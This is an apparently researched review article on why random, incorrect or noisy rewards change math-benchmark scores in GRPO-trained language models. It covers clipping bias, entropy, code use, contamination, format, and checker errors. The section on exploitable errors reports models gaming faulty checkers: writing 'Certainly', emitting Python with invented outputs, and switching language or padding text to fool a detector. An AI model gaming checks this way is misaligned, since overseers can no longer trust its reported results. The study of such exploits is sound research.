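R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, also improved at first without clipping. Its score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps of random rewards, but at around step 150 its updates became enormous and its performance collapsed. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps training stable but supplies no useful learning signal.

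Unlike Shao and colleagues' prompt, Chen and colleagues' prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box. This model's score depends heavily on the prompt, so it may have behaved quite differently in the two experiments even before training. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues departed further from the original setup, with a different training set, a quarter of the maximum response length, a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size.

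Oertell and colleagues also ran a much simpler experiment, without prompts or mathematics, in which a learner chose between two options with the same average reward. GRPO tended to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule, did not. GRPO differs from REINFORCE in two ways: it clips updates and divides by the standard deviation. With a coin-toss reward, that division leaves the average advantage at zero, so clipping is the more likely source of the bias. The experiment supports Shao and colleagues' claim about the rule, but it can't show how large the effect is in a language model.

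### Can a small bias matter?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. They split the quantity that GRPO increases into a raw term, which is its value without clipping, and a correction from upper clipping. With values typical of their training runs, the raw term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction.

The comparison uses absolute values, which ignore a term's sign. But the raw term averages zero under random rewards, so a smaller correction that usually keeps the same sign could eventually outweigh it.

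Suppose each step moves a total by a random push of 17 units, up or down with equal probability, and a steady push of 1 unit upwards. After 100 steps, the random pushes will typically have moved the total by about 170 units and the steady push by 100. After 289 steps, the two contributions are typically the same size. After 2,400 steps, the number of weight updates in one of Shao and colleagues' runs, the steady push has contributed 2,400 units and the random pushes typically about 830.

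Real corrections are unlikely to be that consistent. If only a tenth of the correction pointed steadily in one direction, it would add up to 240 units after 2,400 steps, still less than the chance pushes. Either outcome is possible with a ratio of 17, so the ratio doesn't settle the dispute.

Another problem with the ratio of 17 is that it compares the sizes of terms in the formula, but the weights respond to how those terms change as the weights change. For example, if a token has a positive advantage and a probability ratio of 1.21, clipping reduces its term by less than 1 per cent, from 1.21 to 1.20 times the advantage, but removes its entire push on the weights. The relative strength of the pushes could therefore be well above or below 17.

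Clipping could matter even if it is rare. Clipping one token in a thousand affects about four tokens in a response of 4,096, and those four may be important. *DLER* (2025), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, found that clipped tokens were often improbable words that begin a new step of reasoning. Making a few such words less likely could change how the model approaches a problem, though that study did not use random rewards.

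### Clipping makes the output less varied

The two sides agree more about how clipping affects the entropy of the model's choices. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards steadily lowered entropy with clipping and raised it without clipping. The rise fits their second-order result. They sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions, and for 358 of them the model's probabilities were uneven enough for the theory to predict an increase.

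This finding also counts against their argument about size. Clipping acted on about one token in a thousand, yet it changed whether entropy rose or fell over a whole training run, so a small correction evidently can accumulate.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how. Entropy is the average surprise of the model's choices, where a token's surprise is −log₂ of its probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a surprise of 0.2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a surprise of 5.6. For one of the two simplified training rules they analyse, the average change in entropy under random rewards is, for small updates, proportional to:

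p × (S_low − H) − q × (S_high − H)

H is the current entropy, p is the chance that a token is below the lower limit, and q is the chance that it is above the upper limit. S_low and S_high are the average surprise of the tokens in those two groups. If H is 1 bit and the tokens past either limit have an average surprise of 5.6 bits, both brackets equal 4.6. Entropy then falls if more tokens cross the upper limit than the lower one, and rises if fewer do.

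The signs of the brackets depend on the model. Language models usually put most of their probability on a few tokens, so the tokens that cross a limit tend to be unlikely ones. With some other distributions, the effects could be reversed. The bias in the learning rule therefore depends partly on the token distribution the model learned in pretraining.

Other researchers use the limits to control entropy in ordinary training. *DLER* found that a higher upper limit kept more of the unlikely tokens in the updates and reduced the loss of variety. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a common form of this change, which raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It also notes that reducing the lower limit should let unlikely tokens become rare faster, which would make the output less varied.

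### Lower entropy and higher accuracy

Park and colleagues regard gains from random rewards as a predictable result of this drift towards less varied output. There is some support for the idea, since other researchers have raised scores by training models directly to lower their entropy, without checking any answers. Chen and colleagues cite a formula that one team fitted to its experiments, in which accuracy rises as entropy falls:

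accuracy = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants and a is positive.

In their own results, lower entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for higher accuracy. On the DeepScaleR problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve with clipping, as its entropy fell, or without clipping, as its entropy rose. They then trained the model with clipping on harder problems from past AIME competitions. Entropy fell again, but accuracy fluctuated with little overall improvement, and in one example the model became more predictable and less accurate. Without clipping, entropy rose on the same problems, and some runs improved while others got worse.

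Favouring a model's most common answers might not be enough to raise its accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, and its wrong answer to each question is always the same. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 100 per cent on the first question and falls to zero on the second. Whether the average improves depends on how many questions are of each kind. Chen and colleagues use a related but separate mathematical model, based on how often coin tosses mislabel correct answers, to explain why stronger language models benefit more.

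Shao and colleagues' explanation requires only that the behaviour amplified by clipping happened to produce right answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lower entropy need not help in general, so failures on harder problems are compatible with the explanation. The gains that Chen and colleagues saw without clipping are harder to reconcile with it, because they suggest that something else can also raise the score.

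Results from random rewards vary widely between runs, so comparing a few runs with and without clipping may be misleading. A better test would use many runs from the same starting weights, with both teams' prompts, and report the average change in accuracy. It should also track which habits became more common, since entropy can fall by the same amount whether the model concentrates on a good method or a bad one.

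## What the training brought out: code, remembered answers and format

Random rewards may have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by making it work in code more often, by drawing out answers it remembered from pretraining, or by getting it to present answers in a form the checker could read. A single response can show all three effects, which makes them hard to separate.

### Working in code without running it

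Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. When given a problem about the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program that applies the distance formula, followed it with an "output" of 10.816653826391969, and gave the final answer as 3√13. The model had predicted the output token by token, like any other text, and it is correct to 14 decimal places.

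The table compares the accuracy of responses with and without code before training.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B, trained on worked examples | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Shao and colleagues report two figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy when it answers in prose rather than code, 28.0 and 35.0 per cent, but only the lower one is consistent with its overall score of 49.4 per cent. The Llama models and the original OLMo2-7B never wrote code.

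Code was the most common method in all four models, but it was associated with better results only in the two that Qwen's developers had specialised for mathematics. Amplifying the most common method should therefore help those two models and harm the others.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90 per cent within 15 rounds. Random rewards raised it more gradually, eventually to 95.6 per cent. Rewards for correct answers also raised it at first, but it later fell as the model's prose answers improved.

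### How much switching to code explains

Shao and colleagues tracked which problems the model solved in code or prose before and after training. The counts below are for 150 rounds of random rewards and are calculated from the percentages and totals they report.

| Method before | Method after | Problems | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
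| Prose | Prose | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| Code | Prose | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Code | Code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| All problems | | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Problems on which the model switched from prose to code account for 64 of the 78 extra correct answers, or 82 per cent. The share averaged 58.3 per cent across the different training signals. The model did slightly worse on problems it had already been solving in code, so random rewards don't seem to have improved its code.

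However, these shares include every improvement on the problems that switched, whatever its cause. After 150 rounds, 82 per cent of responses contained code. If nothing had changed except how often the model used each method, its expected score would be:

0.82 × 60.9 + 0.18 × 28.0 = 55.0

The calculated gain is 5.6 points, but the actual gain was 15.6. The calculation assumes that each method keeps its average accuracy from before training, which may not be true if the model also became better at choosing a method for each problem. Something else seems to have changed too, because among the 33 problems that the model answered in prose both before and after training, the number of right answers rose from 15 to 31.

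### Encouraging and forbidding Python

Shao and colleagues tested whether code causes better answers by making untrained models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, and the smaller mathematics model's rose from 36.2 to 60.4. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6, as expected if code helps only models that are good at it.

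The gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any change of prompt might have raised the score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of placeholder Latin that didn't mention Python raised the same model's score by 19.4 points.

Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 rounds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 per cent of its responses. Both mathematics models improved at least as much as they had from the prompt, while the other models improved little.

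Next, they withheld three of the earlier rewards from any response that contained Python. With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 but produced smaller gains on the harder AMC and AIME problems. Rewards for correct answers still helped. Code therefore seems to have been important for the format reward's gain, but the model could benefit from incorrect labels without it.

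This test would not work for random rewards. If only prose responses were eligible for the coin toss, the reward would depend on the response, so it would teach the model to avoid code.

Shao and colleagues treat code as a case study rather than a complete explanation. They mention that training can also reduce repetition, which is also associated with higher accuracy.

### Finishing problems from memory

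*Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, proposes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems during pretraining. To check this, they gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
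| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. When given only the first 40 per cent of each problem, it still reproduced the rest exactly for 39.2 per cent of them.

In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", worked through the problem and correctly answered 7. Llama continued with a different question, about divisors.

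When asked to complete partial questions, Qwen scored 54.6 per cent on MATH-500 but zero on the newer LiveMathBench. Although a good mathematics model can sometimes guess how a question ends, that gap is hard to explain by guessing. The result is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, but it doesn't show that random rewards worked by drawing on them.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model already gave the remembered answers a high probability before training, but scored only about 50 per cent because it rarely used the required answer format. On their account, the clipping bias makes likely tokens, such as those in the remembered answers, even more likely, and the score jumps once the model has learned the format. The contamination explanation therefore partly depends on the format explanation. They don't explain how random rewards would teach the model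 an unlikely format, which a bias towards likely tokens would not obviously do.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination did not affect their training data, because none of their datasets appears among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could still have seen the benchmark questions they used to measure its progress.

### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. One expression with five steps is:

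45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.000365. A checker that gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else would almost never reward the model, so Wu and colleagues used partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b is the true one, the reward is:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 gets almost the full reward. An answer of 8587 gets about 0.50 and one of 8686 about 0.49, so a rough estimate of a large number gets nearly half the full reward.

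Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on problems with five and ten steps, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing each time. With the accurate reward, performance improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on the five-step problems, and those gains faded on the ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which gave worse answers higher scores, quickly made performance collapse.

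Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination rather than mathematical ability. The results fit that conclusion, but the experiment's new problems also differ from MATH-500 in the work they require. Many MATH-500 problems allow a choice of method, whereas the new ones mostly require long calculations with awkward decimals. Writing Python helps little with such calculations if nothing runs the code. A model could therefore gain from using code on new algebra or geometry problems and still show no gain in this experiment.

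They also measured how much the wording of the model's responses overlapped before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model was retrieving memorised answers, not switching to code. But the model already used code on most MATH-500 problems before training, so we should expect considerable overlap even if it switched to code on many of the others.

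### Looking for remembered answers inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, by Lecheng Yan and colleagues, looks inside the model for remembered answers. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less probable under the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the true answers to MATH-500 problems fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues take Qwen's pattern as a sign that training had strengthened a direct route from question to remembered answer while making the model worse at predicting text in general.

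To find that route, they compared the model's 28 layers, the successive stages that process text. They used a method called patching: they ran the untrained model with one layer's activity replaced by activity from the trained model, then checked whether the right answer appeared. Patching the feed-forward parts, where researchers often think the model stores knowledge, restored more answers than patching the attention parts, which carry information between tokens.

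Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a remembered answer and that later layers adapt to that signal. But patching the earlier layers also worked well, so this result alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20. Their other measurements also pointed to those layers, including one that located where the model processed supposedly remembered problems most differently from other problems.

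They then restored some of the trained model's original feed-forward weights to see the effect on problems they called leaked, which the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. Restoring the weights in layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems from 98 to 86 per cent, and restoring those in layers 21 and 22 reduced it by 6 points. Accuracy barely changed on problems the model had got right both before and after training.

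Calling these problems "leaked" assumes what the experiment is meant to show, since a problem can also go from wrong to right because the model used a better method or a readable format. Such problems are also likely to be borderline, so almost any disturbance should affect them more than problems the model always gets right. The untrained model scored 78 per cent on the leaked MATH-500 problems, although by definition it had got them wrong, so the division can't be very reliable. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated because its score rose sharply, but in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems exactly.

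In a more selective experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognise leaked problems from the activity in layer 19, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made the model fail 19 of the 128. The detector never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

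This suggests that at least some of the new successes on MATH-500 depended on something specific to familiar problems. But 109 of the 128 (85 per cent) remained. Some of those may also rely on memory, since Yan and colleagues think the memory route is partly spread across other layers. The experiment can't distinguish answers the model remembers from answers it now works out.

### The score without the chat template

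A chat template surrounds a question with markers that show who is speaking. Developers use it to train models for conversation, but according to Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not trained that way. The model scored 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2 per cent without it. Removing the template therefore produced 108 more correct answers with no change to the model's weights.

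After training on random rewards, Shao and colleagues' model scored 70.8 per cent, slightly less than the untrained model scored without the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the template and returning to a level it could already reach. Results from the version that Qwen's developers trained for conversation support this. It scored 82.2 per cent with the template and 83.6 without, so it had little to recover, and it gained little from spurious rewards.

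Part of the loss may come from answers that the checker can't read. With Qwen's default prompt, the checker could read 78.9 per cent of the untrained model's answers. If the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones, reading them all would raise the score from 49.4 to 62.6 per cent (49.4 ÷ 0.789). Training with the format reward raised the score to 63.2 per cent.

The match is striking, but unreadable answers may well be wrong more often than readable ones, for instance because the model never finished them. The format reward also stopped helping when Shao and colleagues withheld it from responses containing Python. If readability were all that mattered, rewarding boxed answers in prose should still have helped. But this reward also pushed the model towards prose, where it was less accurate, and that loss could have cancelled a gain from readable answers.

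### What each explanation predicts on new problems

The explanations fit together reasonably well on MATH-500. A model might use Python because its pretraining data included a similar solution, arrive at a remembered answer, and put it in a box that the checker can read. Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of the responses the model gave when shown only part of the problem. The explanations lead to different predictions for new problems.

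| What training amplified | When the score on new problems should rise |
|---|---|
| Code reasoning | When the model already favours code and code works better than prose |
| Remembered answers | Not at all, because there are no answers to remember |
| Answer format | When the model can solve the problems but presents its answers badly; a better prompt should give much the same gain |

Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in well-known problems changed, but stopped using code when the same problem came with a different story. This behavior lies between a remembered answer and a general skill. The model may have remembered how to solve problems with a certain wording, which would help more with new numbers than with new wording. In Interconnects, Lambert recommends studying this further with MATH-Perturb, a benchmark of altered problems, though most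 of the benchmark's analysis covers models trained to follow instructions rather than the base models in his own paper.

Random rewards produced no clear improvement in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. If they reliably brought out memorised material or repaired formatting, they should have helped this model, which completed 21.2 per cent of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60 per cent of the text and scored 27.6 points lower with the chat template than without it. The code-reasoning explanation fits the result better, because the model already used code in 92 per cent of its responses and did worse with code than with prose. This evidence is only suggestive, since Qwen2.5-7B remembered less of MATH-500 than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

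Yan and colleagues found a small gain on LiveMathBench after training with spurious rewards, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better-formatted answers and to abilities the model already had. Wu and colleagues also attribute the small gains on five-step arithmetic to format.

Contamination also cannot explain every gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues' OLMo model improved on newly generated arithmetic, where it had no benchmark answers to remember. Contamination could still have contributed to Qwen's MATH-500 gains, because the two models may have improved for different reasons. A more direct test would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards many times, then compare its gains on MATH-500 with its gains on new problems of the same type and difficulty, with and without the chat template. A gain only on MATH-500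 would suggest that the model remembered answers, while a gain that disappeared without the template would suggest that format was responsible.

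## What a truthful reward adds

Rewards for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 7.7 points more than random rewards did. To find out what truthful rewards contribute, researchers have gradually increased the checker's error rate and looked for the point where learning slows, stops or goes wrong.

### How checker errors weaken the signal

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how a checker's false-positive rate, ρ⁺, and false-negative rate, ρ⁻, affect the average reward it gives:

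average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward

The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term, ρ⁺, is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Suppose a share q of the group's answers are right, and write J for 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The group's average reward is then ρ⁺ + Jq, and subtracting it leaves:

right answer: J × (1 − q)

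wrong answer: −J × q

A perfect checker would give correct answers 1 − q and incorrect answers −q. Random errors therefore shrink the average push on every answer by the factor J, without changing its sign. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the push but not its sign.

If the two error rates are equal, J is 1 minus twice that rate. The table applies this to a round of 64 questions with 16 answers each, half of them right.

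| Rate of each error | J | Total advantage of the right answers, on average | Typical chance variation in that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 512 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | about 410 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.5 | about 260 | 14 |
| 40% | 0.2 | about 100 | 16 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Rewards from a checker that is wrong 40 per cent of the time still push learning towards right answers about six times as strongly as chance pushes it in either direction. Over many rounds, the useful pushes add up while the chance ones partly cancel. If the checker is wrong 50 per cent of the time, its rewards give no overall push towards right answers.

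### Accuracy at different noise levels

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for 500 rounds, using a variant of GRPO and a deliberately corrupted checker. The table shows each model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Checker | J | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 20.6% | 16.2% |
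| No errors | 1 | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers | 0.8 | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers | 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers | 0.8 | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers | 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Halving J lowered Qwen's score by 1 to 4 points and OLMo's by 6 to 14. Egashira and colleagues say that random errors delay learning, since a weaker signal takes longer to produce the same change. OLMo may have lost more partly because 500 rounds were too few.

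Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens less random, produced some of the gain without any reward. The untrained scores in the table come from sampling at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, the untrained Qwen scored 53.3 per cent, which is half of the way to its score after error-free training. The untrained OLMo rose only to 28.3 per cent, about a sixth of the way.

Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.85 per cent on MATH-500 with no reversed rewards, less than 4 points more than with 40 per cent reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30 per cent. J was 0.4 at that level, which predicts slow learning rather than collapse, so a model's tolerance for noise depends on more than J.

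It also matters whether errors affect whole groups of responses or individual ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with programming tasks in which Plesner and colleagues reversed every reward in up to 15 per cent of groups, and performance fell by less than 2 points. Reversing the rewards of 10 per cent of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. If all 16 answers in a group are right, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the advantages stay at zero. Reversing only one gives that right answer an advantage of −3.87, a much larger penalty than it would get in an evenly divided group.

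### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones, so the rate of systematic errors can change during training. Egashira and colleagues tested several kinds of systematic error.

| What the checker wrongly accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
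| Any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Once the model has learned to write "Certainly" every time, every response in the group earns the same reward, so comparing them gives no learning signal. Learning stops, but the model can still do arithmetic. The "python" rule harmed arithmetic much more because the models also learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and they got the sum wrong.

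Shao and colleagues had also rewarded the word "python", and it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could often predict what its code would print. The same reward therefore helped one model and ruined two others, depending on what each already tended to do when it wrote the word. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training on the sums, so the faulty rule never applied and the model learned almost as if the checker were perfect.

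To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues calculated the advantage that a perfect checker would give each response, then averaged it over the responses containing a given phrase. A positive average means the phrase tends to accompany right answers. Rewarding "to the result", which was common and had a positive average, left the model at 68 per cent accuracy. Rewarding "reason step by", which was equally common but had a negative average, reduced accuracy to 2 per cent because the model began repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" also had a negative average but was about half as common. When it was rewarded, the model stopped using it and reached 89 per cent accuracy.

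Systematic false negatives did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo put repetitive English words into its responses, which fooled the language detector.

Wrong answer keys are another systematic error. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier successes with supposedly all-wrong labels came from correct answers mixed in among them. After removing these, they found that training on wrong labels left models 8 to 10 per cent less accurate than training on clean data. This comparison doesn't rule out a smaller gain from wrong labels. Shao and colleagues' gain from incorrect labels was also five points below their gain from correct ones.

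### The majority vote as a partial answer key

A majority-vote reward uses no answer key, but it isn't random. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right answer will usually be the most common one. The most common answer is then more likely to be right than a typical single attempt, and training can make the model give it more often.

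When the majority answers a question correctly, the vote is a perfect checker and J is 1. When the majority is wrong, the vote gives the same reward as Shao and colleagues' incorrect labels, and J is negative. Whether the reward helps overall depends on how many questions of each kind are in the training set.

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 64 answers to each question and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of middling frequency were unpredictable. Training on the vote, using the test questions without their answers, raised MATH-500 scores considerably:

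| Model | Before | After majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6% | 63.7% |

Llama improved even though coin-toss rewards did nothing for the same model in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Its answers contained useful information, but it needed a reward that depended on those answers to learn from it.

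Yu and colleagues also found that GRPO reinforces individual answers most strongly when the vote is least trustworthy. If only 2 of 16 answers match the winning one, each of them gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 if 12 match. Replacing these advantages with a fixed +1 or −1 raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 73.0 to 75.0 per cent.

### One attempt or many

Researchers disagree about whether even a perfect reward teaches a model anything new. Much of the argument rests on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

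pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Benchmarks usually report pass@1. Pass@k with a large k shows which problems a model can solve, even if only rarely. One score can rise while the other falls, as in this invented example of two questions.

| | Pass@1 before training | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder question | 2% | 0.1% | 99% | 23% |
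| Average | 16% | 45% | nearly 100% | 61% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their untrained versions overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, could widen that range.

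With enough attempts, a model may get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On a set of school-level problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck does not seem to explain the untrained model's successes, though the samples are small.

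Later evidence for the same view varies in strength. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and calls this result decisive. Those pass@64 scores would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could come from a single problem.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives a much broader test. It compares 20 published models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Yang split each change in score into three parts: finishing before a length limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part subtracts the reverse cases, in which only the starting model succeeded.

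When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 per cent of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when Yang let them write more. Where the starting models already had enough room, the trained models gained mostly by being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, five (3.5 per cent) still counted as newly solved after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

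The untrained model does not always overtake the trained one when both get many attempts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, error-free training lowered Qwen's pass@16 from 93.8 to 91.0 per cent, measured against the untrained model at the lower temperature, but raised OLMo's from 81.0 to 96.2 per cent. The untrained OLMo might still catch up with hundreds of attempts. With Wu and colleagues' accurate reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts on newly generated arithmetic.

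Yang cites a report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. But when Yang tested ProRL v2, a model from that line of work, all of its gain on physics at its own training limit came from finishing more often. This counts against the claim for physics, though longer training could still help with other kinds of problem.

### Rewarding partial progress

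The usual reward is sparse, meaning that a response earns nothing unless its final answer is right. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of 16 responses will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. Experimenters who teach pigeons to peck avoid this problem by shaping the act in stages.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tried the equivalent on one AIME problem. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which leads to the answer, 117. For their dense reward, a second language model gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution. They also prepared two versions of the model, one trained on the correct answer and the other trained away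 from it.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a reward that is detailed and accurate enough can teach a model behaviour that it rarely produces at the start. They report that the unmodified model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the solution they had used to prepare the first version. This is some evidence that reward can lead a model to build a new method from existing pieces.

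By Yue and colleagues' standard, though, the unmodified model could already solve the problem. At 3.9 per cent per attempt, it would succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 92 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the trained model succeeded in a single attempt. Clay and colleagues also trained and tested the model on the same problem, so the result does not show whether it learned a method it could use on other problems.

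The version that started at zero is the more direct test of new ability, and it never reached the right answer. Its average dense reward rose to about 0.6, so it got some of the intermediate steps right. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether the term means a new step, a new combination of steps or a complete solution.

### Why random rewards cannot settle the dispute

A gain from random rewards shows that a model could improve without being told which answers were right. A truthful reward may still have other effects, even when it produces a similar gain. For example, only correct rewards eventually made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use less code and more prose again.

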